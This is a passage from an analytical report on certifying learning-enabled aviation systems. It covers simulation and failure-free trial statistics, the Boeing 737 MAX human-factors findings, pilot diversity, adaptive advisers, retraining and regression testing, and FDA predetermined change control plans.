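The best-developed example of testing across situations comes from collision avoidance. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of collision, but Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) note in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that its logic is difficult to modify.

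For its successor, ACAS X, engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how sensors err, and assigned costs to outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the instruction with the lowest expected cost for each situation and stored the answers in a table. If simulations show poor behaviour, engineers can adjust the costs and recalculate the table. All of this tuning takes place on the ground. In flight, the table stays fixed, so for approval purposes ACAS X resembles a learned system, although the table comes from optimisation and not from training on examples. (The neural networks in the studies above are experimental attempts to compress such tables to fit on aircraft computers.)

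Testers measure the benefit with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the ratio is 0.1, the system removes 90% of the risk, after allowing for any collisions it causes.

To estimate the ratio, testers need a large supply of realistic encounters. Lincoln Laboratory (2008) developed a statistical model of encounters in which air traffic control would probably intervene, and a method for drawing random examples from it. To test version 7.1 of TCAS, the laboratory created 500,000 encounters and ran them with various combinations of equipment and pilot response. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* covers a revision to ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X intended to replace TCAS. The evaluators simulated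 encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours and compared the results with those of TCAS 7.1.

Simulation can reach such numbers because it skips the long periods when no other aircraft is nearby. But the European encounter model draws on roughly 12 million flight hours of radar data, so each recorded hour is the basis for about 2,500 simulated ones. Behaviour missing from the recordings will appear in the simulation only if the model happens to generate it. Collision estimates also depend on how simulations treat pilots and sensors. Those that vary sensor errors and pilots' responses have often produced higher estimates than conventional simulations, and the difference was larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

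For a changing system, the encounter model is more useful than any one set of results, because testers can use it again when an update may have invalidated the old results. The approach adviser's manufacturer could build a similar model of landing approaches and run each new version through it overnight. The manufacturer would need to sample new approaches each time, since engineers who repeatedly tune the system against the same ones will gradually fit it to the test. It would also need to revise the model whenever the operation changed.

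### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose the adviser gives bad advice with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent. The chance of n approaches without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5%.

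The target should come from the safety assessment. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a component that detects no-entry signs and warns pilots taxiing towards a prohibited area. Losing the warning is a minor failure, so it may happen up to once per 1,000 flight hours. The analysis divides this allowance among the possible causes and assumes an average of two signs per flight, which gives the AI component a target of at most 1 miss in 5,000. By the formula above, engineers would need about 15,000 trials without a miss to support this target.

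If the approach adviser's limit is 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The limit applies to the average failure rate over the approaches in the test. Pai shows that a fixed network's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the rate rises if those inputs become more common. An average can also hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. If strong tailwinds on wet runways account for 1% of approaches, a random sample of 30,000 will contain only about 300 of them. Even with no failures in those 300, the test supports a limit of only 1 in 100 for those conditions.

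The manufacturer may therefore have to show that the limit holds in each situation separately. Three wind bands, two runway surfaces and a split between day and night make 12 situations. Showing that the limit holds with 95% confidence in each one takes 30,000 trials per situation, or 360,000 in total. Showing with 95% confidence that it holds in all 12 at once takes about 55,000 trials per situation, or 660,000 in total. Differences among users would multiply the number of situations again.

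The fleet of 200 aircraft in the earlier example makes 1,200 approaches a day, so it could complete 30,000 in 25 days. If all 12 situations were equally common, it could complete 30,000 in each, or 360,000 in total, in 300 days. But it would take almost seven years to collect 30,000 examples of a situation that occurs in 1% of approaches. The approaches would also have to be independent, which is doubtful if many of them took place at one airport in the same week of storms.

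If an update invalidates the evidence, the manufacturer must repeat all the trials. With four such updates a year, it would need 1.44 million failure-free trials annually, more than three times the number of approaches the fleet makes. Simulation is then the only practical option. The problem is worse for an adviser that changes after every landing, because each version completes only one approach, and one failure-free trial shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is no more than 95%.

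### Where testing alone runs out

A good simulator can supply these numbers for failures with modest consequences. For catastrophic failures, the limit is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would require about three billion failure-free hours. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that many.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to predict reliability from how the failure rate falls as programmers correct faults, but at very low rates this also takes an impractical amount of testing. The other is to run several independently written programs and choose the output by vote. This works only if the programs fail independently, and experiments had shown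 that separate teams make related mistakes. Measuring how often the programs fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone with no strong initial opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it about even odds of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours of safe operation, that person would need to have seen roughly a billion hours already. They also considered other evidence, such as a good development process or a record of success with similar products, and found it too weak to make up for the missing hours.

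ACAS X's 30 billion simulated hours do not refute these arguments, because a simulated hour can replace a real one only if the simulator is accurate enough to support the claim being made. Nobody can check a simulator's accuracy at the level of one failure in a billion hours. For conventional systems, analysis and traceable development provide the evidence that testing cannot. Neural networks lack that traceability, which is a good reason not to use them for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, unless a conventional component can contain their failures.

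### Reusing evidence after a change

With Bayesian methods, engineers can also avoid having to restart testing from scratch after every update. If version 1 of the adviser has a long clean record, they can begin with a favourable opinion of version 2 and run fewer trials. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao develop a cautious form of this idea in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), combining the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement.

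The saving depends heavily on that confidence. Suppose assessors initially believe there is a 90% chance that version 2 meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that the update has damaged it, and they want to reach 95% confidence. Assume also, generously, that an undamaged version 2 never gives bad advice. The odds of damage must then fall from 1:9 to 1:19. If a damaged version fails with probability q in each trial, m failure-free trials multiply the odds of damage by (1 − q)ᵐ, so the assessors need about 0.75 ÷ q trials. If they start at 50% confidence, they need about 2.9 ÷ q.

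| Failure rate if the update did damage | Trials needed, starting at 90% | Trials needed, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75 | 290 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750 | 2,900 |
| Just above 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 29,000 |

With 90% initial confidence, the assessors can skip at least three-quarters of the original 30,000 trials. At 50%, they can skip almost none in the last row. The last row describes a realistic case, because retraining may slightly worsen the advice in one uncommon situation without causing obvious trouble elsewhere. An assessor who assumes that any damage will be severe can justify a very short test, but that test will miss mild damage. If an undamaged version also fails occasionally, the assessors need even more trials.

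Version 1's record cannot justify the 90% on its own, because it contains no information about the effect of retraining. The assessors also need evidence about the update or the manufacturer's previous updates. By the zero-failure calculation, they would need 29 harmless updates in a row to put the chance of damage below 10%. At four releases a year, this would take more than seven years, and someone would have to test each release thoroughly enough to know that it was harmless. The assessors would also have to assume that the next update resembles the previous 29, which is hard to defend if it introduces a new sensor or a new kind of runway.

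## Testing with users of different backgrounds

Trials of an AI component can show how often its advice is wrong, but how much harm wrong advice does depends on how much pilots rely on it. Even correct advice fails if pilots misread it or act on it too late. The manufacturer therefore has to test the component together with people like those who will use it.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues make this argument for air traffic management in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*. They write that an AI component's safety depends on how it interacts with other systems, people and procedures. They also consider standard safety assessment methods poorly suited to human performance. A fault tree, for example, traces an accident back to combinations of failures, and it works best when each failure has a stable probability. A pilot's chance of missing an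 alert varies with what else is happening and whether the last three alerts were false.

The FAA wants to handle such problems as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation does not have.

### What the flight-deck rule requires

The central rule is numbered 25.1302 in both the US and European codes for large aeroplanes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that examined the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal accidents, quotes the rule's opening in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended function. The manufacturer must show this for each item alone and in combination with the rest of the cockpit. Later paragraphs of the rule require equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, to let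 the crew intervene, and, as far as practicable, to help them manage their likely errors.

A system that changes is hard to keep predictable. If pilots have learned that the approach adviser warns of any approach more than 15 knots too fast, and retraining raises that limit to 20, they will be confused when it gives no warning at 18 knots, even if 20 is a sound limit.

Much also depends on what "qualified" means. Official guidance lets a manufacturer assume that the crew has had training and checks on the equipment. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, says it found no further guidance on who counts as a qualified crew. Requirements vary widely between countries. JATR points out that a US airline pilot needs 1,500 flight hours before being hired, whereas some other countries require only a commercial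 licence for co-pilots.

In a later paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), GAMA lists characteristics to consider when choosing test pilots, including training, language, flight hours and previous aircraft. Recent flying experience and familiarity with automation also matter for a system that gives advice. The table lists possible effects, which a test would have to check.

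| Difference | Possible effect on use of the approach adviser |
|---|---|
| Total experience | A newer pilot may defer to bad advice; a veteran may dismiss good advice |
| Previous aircraft type | A pilot may take a tone to mean what a similar tone meant on the old type |
| Training system | One airline teaches crews to go around at once; another teaches them to confirm the problem first |
| Language | A message in a second language may take longer to understand under stress |
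| Recency | A pilot back from long leave may be slower to respond |
| Familiarity with automation | A pilot used to reliable automation may check the advice less often |

Because experience could help or hurt, the manufacturer can't simply test the least experienced pilots and assume that everyone else will do better.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The accidents killed 346 people and both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that did not learn from experience. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor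 reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined the original safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. That classification relied on four assumptions about pilots:

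- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without needing a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the stabiliser.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. In ten seconds, roughly the length of the first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight, it would move 2.7 degrees. According to JATR, Boeing considered repeated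 activations no worse than a single one because it assumed that the crew would fully correct each in turn.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator, but the engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots felt the control forces and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The test did not include the failed sensor that could cause the stabiliser to move, so it left out the other warnings that the sensor would set off.

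In the accidents, those warnings came before MCAS activated. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, which normally warns of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered every push except the last few, which they countered only partly.

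A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew on with the manual trim wheel and landed. Two flights can't show which difference between the crews mattered, but they refute the assumption that qualified crews will respond alike.

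The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured movements consistent with the switches being back on. MCAS acted once more and the nose dropped.

The pilots had been told little about MCAS. Boeing removed a description of it from the draft operating manual around early 2016, and JATR found no formal process for specialists in different fields to agree to the removal. The FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. NTSB records that the new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The written instruction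 did not prevent the Ethiopian crash four months later.

Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous model, the 737 NG. This assumption affected the aircraft's design as well as the tests. Boeing used it to argue for exemptions from newer rules, including some on cockpit alerts, saying that differences between the models might confuse pilots. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had never flown the NG.

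During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high speeds to low ones. Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same classification. However, JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C, and the FAA certified revision E. Boeing never identified MCAS as subject to rule 25.1302, and nobody designed human-factors tests for it. The manufacturer of a retrained approach adviser could make a similar mistake by testing each version's accuracy while relying on old findings about how pilots respond.

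### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a failure promptly and correctly, they consider every alert that could accompany it. It also recommended that they change the design, procedures or training where necessary to limit the harm if pilots respond differently. It asked the FAA to develop sound methods for validating such assumptions and to set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action to take first.

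The JATR panel wanted a validated response time for each failure, and test cases in which pilots do not do what the manufacturer expects. It found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline crews. It recommended that training assessments done outside an aircraft use airline captains and first officers with a range of experience, and asked the FAA to publish the participants' experience and qualifications.

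GAMA notes that test pilots' training helps them detect weaknesses in an interface, but it considers airline pilots the closest match to the eventual users. A manufacturer can reasonably use test pilots to look for problems and airline pilots to measure how often those problems lead to crew errors.

### What has changed since

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the text reproduced by GAMA, it gave the FAA a year to revise its policies so that operational evaluations use pilots of varying experience from airlines expected to fly the aircraft. Another section requires realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, backed by test data, analysis or other technical validation, before a new or modified airliner can be certified. That requirement applies only after the FAA has issued regulations following an expert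 review.

The FAA's review of the MAX before it returned to service also dealt with the design. FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues. These were sensible places to start, because the crew has less to get right when a fault is rare or has little effect.

In Europe, EASA published a memorandum in 2022 on human factors in hazard assessment and proposed changes to its version of 25.1302. By December 2025, its guidance described how to test equipment through realistic scenarios. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has a chapter on human factors that covers explanations during operation, human-AI teamwork, interface styles, and the handling of errors and failures.

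These changes have not settled who should take part in the tests. GAMA reported in December 2025 that existing guidance calls for representative pilots but gives no detailed criteria for selecting them. GAMA offers its own voluntary method and acknowledges that finding a representative group can be difficult and costly.

### Evidence on response and reliance

The assumption that pilots respond within four seconds has little support. JATR found no studies to justify it and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Several FAA studies found that private and other general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that active airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected.

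This evidence undermines the assumption that every pilot has the same response time, but it does not isolate the effect of experience. General aviation pilots and airline pilots fly different aircraft, with different equipment and often different numbers of crew. The studies also concern malfunctions, whereas the question with the approach adviser is how pilots rely on its advice. They could accept bad advice or reject good advice. A test that counted only the first error would give a perfect score to a pilot who rejected all advice and so gained nothing from the adviser.

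To measure the effect of experience, researchers would give newer and experienced pilots the same approaches, with a mix of good and bad advice, and record how often each group follows bad advice or rejects good advice. Each pilot should also fly some approaches with no advice, because researchers could otherwise mistake poor judgement for excessive trust. If 10% of newer pilots and 1% of experienced pilots respond too late to bad advice, a study would need about 100 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

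### How the mix of pilots changes the result

Suppose those are the true rates, so that 90% of newer pilots and 99% of experienced pilots respond in time. The overall rate of late responses depends on how many of each there are:

late responses = share experienced × 1% + share newer × 10%

If experienced pilots respond late 1% of the time and newer pilots 10% of the time, a test group that is 90% experienced has a late-response rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. At an airline where 60% of the pilots are newer, the rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. This is more than three times the test rate, even though the adviser is identical and each group performs as it did in the test.

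A small test might reveal no problem. If each experienced pilot has a 99% chance of responding in time and each newer pilot has a 90% chance, the probability that 18 experienced pilots and two newer ones all respond in time is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.90², or about 68%.

Reporting results for each group separately would solve this, because an airline could then weight them to match its own workforce. A manufacturer could also limit the share of newer pilots. If the safety assessment allows 3% of responses to be late, newer pilots may make up no more than 22% of the total. An airline that exceeded this limit after a hiring wave would be outside the tested conditions, as it would be if it opened a route to a steeper runway.

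Separate results require more newer pilots. By the earlier zero-failure calculation, the manufacturer needs 29 who all respond in time to support a limit of 10% late responses, and about 300 for a limit of 1%. Asking 20 pilots to repeat the test 15 times also produces 300 responses, but a pilot who is slow once is likely to be slow again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

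effective number = total responses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of responses per pilot and ρ measures how alike one pilot's responses are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 responses give about as much information as 58 independent ones. Repetition also removes the surprise, because the pilots will be looking for more bad advice after the first piece.

The number of participants needed grows quickly when several differences matter at once. Six differences with two levels each make 64 kinds of pilot, and testing 29 of each would take 1,856 people. To search for problems early, six well-chosen profiles are enough to include every pair of characteristics, such as a newer pilot working in a second language, but six people can't establish a failure rate. If the safety case needs a very low rate of late responses to a surprising event, it is better to change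 the design so that safety does not depend on a fast response.

The FAA's roadmap describes a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others because of bias in its training data. The FAA treats this as a safety matter, and the designer must show that the monitor works across the whole community of pilots. A high average detection rate would not be enough, because it can hide poor performance in a smaller group. For example, if the monitor detected 98% of medical emergencies among 90% of pilots and 68% among the rest, its overall detection rate would be 95%, but it would miss almost a third of emergencies in the smaller group.

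### When the system adapts to each user

All these calculations assume that every pilot uses the same system. Lanzi and colleagues note that profiling could help tune an assistant to its user, though they call the technique controversial and expect it to bring new challenges. The version of the approach adviser that keeps notes on each captain would use profiling in this way.

Adaptation could reduce some differences in how well a system works for different users. The adviser could speak earlier to a pilot who needs more time to understand a message. A health monitor could learn each pilot's normal heart rate instead of comparing everyone with an average drawn mostly from one group. But if a pilot's heart condition worsened slowly, the monitor could learn to treat the illness as normal.

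Adaptation can also remove a safety margin. Suppose a fixed adviser gives its advice six seconds before the crew must act. One captain usually responds in two seconds, so an adaptive version learns to wait until three seconds remain, which gives it more data and produces fewer false alarms. If another alert sounds at the same moment as the advice and the captain takes five seconds to respond, the response is two seconds late, whereas with the fixed adviser it would have been one second early. The 99% success rate measured for experienced pilots would no longer apply, because it depended on the longer warning.

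The pilot and the adviser can also influence each other. If the adviser adapts to a captain who often settles late on the final path by warning less often, the captain may take the lack of warnings as approval and settle even later. A one-day simulator test would miss this gradual change, so the manufacturer would have to follow the same pilots for months.

Airliners have two pilots, which raises the problem of whose preferences the adviser should follow. An airline with 500 captains and 500 first officers has 250,000 possible pairs. If a first officer flew yesterday with a captain who gets early advice, they may take the adviser's silence today as reassurance, when it is only waiting longer because the captain is different. This weakens a basic advantage of qualifying pilots by aircraft type.

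The manufacturer cannot test every profile, but it can limit what a profile changes. It might let the adviser give a message between six and nine seconds before action is needed, choose short or long wording, and use one of two volumes. That leaves eight extreme combinations to test with pilots of different backgrounds, plus a random sample of settings in between in case the worst one is not at an extreme. The definition of an unsafe approach should stay the same for everyone. The manufacturer should also compare the adaptive adviser with a fixed one for each group of pilots, since the adaptive one could help experienced captains but give newer ones worse results.

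## Retraining on service data and approving each new version

Regulators already allow engineers to retrain the approach adviser on the ground with recordings from service, if they get each new version approved. The FAA also values the recordings because they show how well the current version is working and how urgently it needs correcting. But the agency has no settled method for deciding how much evidence a new version needs. Its roadmap says only that future methods should be "sufficient and proportional".

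### From recordings to a candidate version

The fleet of 200 aircraft in the earlier example makes 438,000 approaches a year. If an expert needed five minutes to judge whether each one should have ended in a go-around, labelling them all would take 36,500 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The engineers therefore have to choose which approaches to label. They might include every approach on which the pilots rejected the advice, every approach near a limit such as the ten-knot tailwind, and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, they would miss errors that nobody noticed at the time.

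The experts should not see what the current version advised. If they tend to defer to it, its mistakes become the "right answers" that the next version learns from.

The engineers then set aside some of the labelled approaches for testing. Choosing them at random is risky, because ten aircraft landing on the same runway in the same storm produce nearly identical data, and some would end up in the training set and others in the test set. It is safer to set aside all the approaches from particular airports or weeks.

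### The W-shaped process and its missing half

Aircraft engineers usually picture development as a V. The left arm runs down from the whole aircraft's requirements to each component's, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the component, the system and the aircraft. For AI components, EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*. Developers derive requirements for the AI component, prepare the data, choose the network's architecture and training procedure, train the model and verify the learning process, going back a step if something fails. They then install the trained model on the target computer, verify it there and test it at each higher level.

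The W-shaped process ends with these tests. Christensen and colleagues propose adding four steps from ordinary software practice: release, deploy, operate and monitor. Developers would then use what they learn from monitoring in the next pass through the W. Networks would stay frozen in service. For systems whose failure would be serious, the proposal has two loops. In the fast loop, developers try out improvements on their own premises. In the slow loop, only a mature version goes through certification and onto aircraft. A film recommender in the cabin entertainment system, at level E, could simply update over the air.

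*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes monitoring the component, the system and the whole fleet, and using the findings to trigger retraining, a design update or a notice to the regulator. It warns that current frameworks prescribe no mechanism for retraining and recertification, so retraining could happen without enough oversight. This warning is overstated for approved aircraft, because the FAA requires safety assurance of every new version. The real gap is in the method, because both proposals put the steps in a sensible order but neither gives a figure for how far performance must fall before engineers retrain, or for how much testing the new version needs.

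### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose engineers run the old and new versions of the adviser on the same 100,000 test approaches. The old version gives bad advice 1,000 times and the new one 800 times. On 500 approaches, both versions give bad advice.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 98,700 | 300 |
| **Old version wrong** | 500 | 500 |

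Over 100,000 approaches, the new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors but gives bad advice on 300 approaches where the old one was right, so the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. Engineers call these new errors regressions. Their importance depends partly on where they occur. If all 300 involve strong tailwinds on wet runways, which make up 1% of approaches, the new version is wrong on at least 30% of those. The kind of error also matters. If the 500 corrected errors were all needless go-arounds and the 300 regressions were all approaches that the crew should have abandoned, the new version would be more dangerous despite its lower failure rate.

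A common way to compare two versions on the same cases is McNemar's test. It ignores the cases on which the versions do equally well and checks whether the changes run mainly in one direction. With b regressions and c corrections, the test statistic is:

(c − b)² ÷ (c + b) = (500 − 300)² ÷ 800 = 50

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the new version is clearly better on average. However, the test does not limit regressions, and an approval needs a limit. Engineers could set a maximum regression rate for each situation and allow no regressions on a list of critical cases, such as reconstructed accidents and flaws that earlier updates corrected.

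Comparing two versions of a system on the same cases can reveal regressions only if the comparison counts right and wrong answers. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested two versions of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The versions agreed on 290 of 300 patients. The published accuracy figures imply that, of the ten changed diagnoses, eight became right and two became wrong. The study reports a McNemar result of p = 1.00, but this compares how often the two versions give a positive diagnosis, and each did so for 63 patients. Comparing how often they are right, using the eight-to-two split, gives p ≈ 0.11, which is also not significant.

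### Forgetting

Retraining can also make a network lose abilities. The network uses the same weights in every situation, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the examples the engineers supply. If a year's recordings include few wet runways, the adjustments that improve the network's advice on dry runways can worsen its advice on wet ones.

To detect this, engineers can keep a test set for each situation and compare the new version with the best earlier result:

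forgetting = best earlier accuracy − current accuracy

Suppose versions 1, 2 and 3 of the adviser are right on 98.0%, 99.0% and 98.2% of wet-runway approaches. Version 3 is slightly better than version 1, but its failure rate is 1.8%, up from 1.0% in version 2. Comparing version 3 only with version 1 would not reveal this increase.

The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to mix older recordings into every training run. Engineers can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier performance, although this may preserve old mistakes too. Both methods still require the separate test sets, which detect forgetting only in the situations they include.

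### Which evidence survives an update

Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful, because much of the evidence does not depend on the network's exact weights. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* describes a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters. Its developers store the trained weights in a separate data file, so they can retrain the network without changing the software code or the evidence for it. They also require every new set of weights to stay within a fixed size limit, and they design the software to remain numerically stable for any weights within that limit. Staying within the limit does not ensure accurate estimates, so they must repeat the accuracy tests for each new set. The average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and the tested model achieved 1.9%.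 Because this is an average, a retrained model could meet the requirement and still be much less accurate than the previous version in some cases.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) offer a more general rule. Engineers would write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If an updated component still meets the same contract, they may need to reassess only that component. If the update changes what the outputs mean, several claims about the rest of the system may no longer be valid. Even without an update, drift can invalidate evidence such as the tests engineers used to set a threshold.

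For example, suppose the cockpit display hides advice when the adviser's confidence is below 80%. If retraining makes the network more confident in general, more bad advice will pass the threshold, even though the output format is unchanged. The table applies this reasoning to an adviser retrained with the same inputs and architecture.

| Evidence | After retraining | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the software code | Survives | The weights are separate data |
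| Computing time | Survives | The processor does the same number of calculations |
| Description of the operational design domain | Survives if the operation is unchanged | It describes the operation and not the network |
| Failure rate in each situation | Lapses | It depends directly on the weights |
| Confidence threshold | Lapses | Engineers set it using the old version's outputs |
| Pilots' response times | Survives only if the timing and pattern of advice are unchanged | Pilots respond to what they have come to expect |

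The last row shows a weakness in the contract approach. A contract covers only written expectations, but pilots form others as they use the system. The earlier change in the speed warning, from 15 knots to 20, could satisfy every written requirement and still mislead crews.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording the links between claims, evidence and assumptions in a "continuous assurance case", which engineers would revise as service data arrive. This would make it easier to find the claims that an update affects. But the work is a research agenda and does not set rules for deciding when evidence has lapsed. Until such rules exist, assessors will have to decide case by case, and they should treat evidence as lapsed when they are unsure.

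### Classification, release and a way back

The manufacturer then has to classify the new version as either a major change or a minor one, which has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. In the United States, a minor change can go ahead under an FAA-accepted method before the manufacturer submits any supporting data. The classification therefore affects whether the authority examines the evidence before release.

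Engineers cannot tell from the weights how retraining has changed an adviser's behaviour, so they have to compare the old and new versions and finish much of the testing before they know whether the change is major or minor. A sensible default would be to treat retraining as a major change unless the comparison shows no appreciable difference in any situation. A wider operational design domain, a new sensor or a different warning limit should count as major regardless of accuracy, because each changes an assumption behind the original approval.

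After approval, the manufacturer can limit the damage from a missed flaw by releasing the update to a few aircraft first. Suppose version 2 has a flaw that produces bad advice once in 1,000 approaches, and the manufacturer needs two weeks to notice the flaw and withdraw the update. Crews will receive bad advice about 17 times if the whole fleet has the update, but only about once if ten aircraft have it. The drawback is that pilots who move between aircraft will use both versions.

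The manufacturer should also keep version 1 approved and ready to reinstall in case version 2 has to be withdrawn. If version 2 was installed together with a new display or data format, version 1 may no longer work with the rest of the aircraft. Engineers should test the return to version 1 before they release version 2.

### Change plans approved in advance

A separate approval for every version takes time, and medicine has developed an alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve a plan for later changes together with the device itself. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the plan into three parts:

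- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each must achieve.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with pass marks set beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

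Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. For devices in the strictest approval category, this is allowed only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

The FDA's draft guidance for devices in general says that a predetermined change control plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications", according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A device that departs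 from its plan generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

Fibresolve's second version was developed under such a plan. It adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the chest scan and combines the original network with a new one. The developers had to show that its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than ten percentage points worse than in version 1. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. When a patient has no lung-capacity measurement, as was the case for 29 patients, the system uses version 1.

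Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues show that a plan can work for a substantial change. But the margin was generous, because a loss of ten points from 41% would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 had found. The plan did also set minimum levels for both measures. The 300 patients were the same ones used in the study that supported version 1's authorisation. Reusing them allows a clean comparison, but each further reuse makes it easier to fit new versions to the test.

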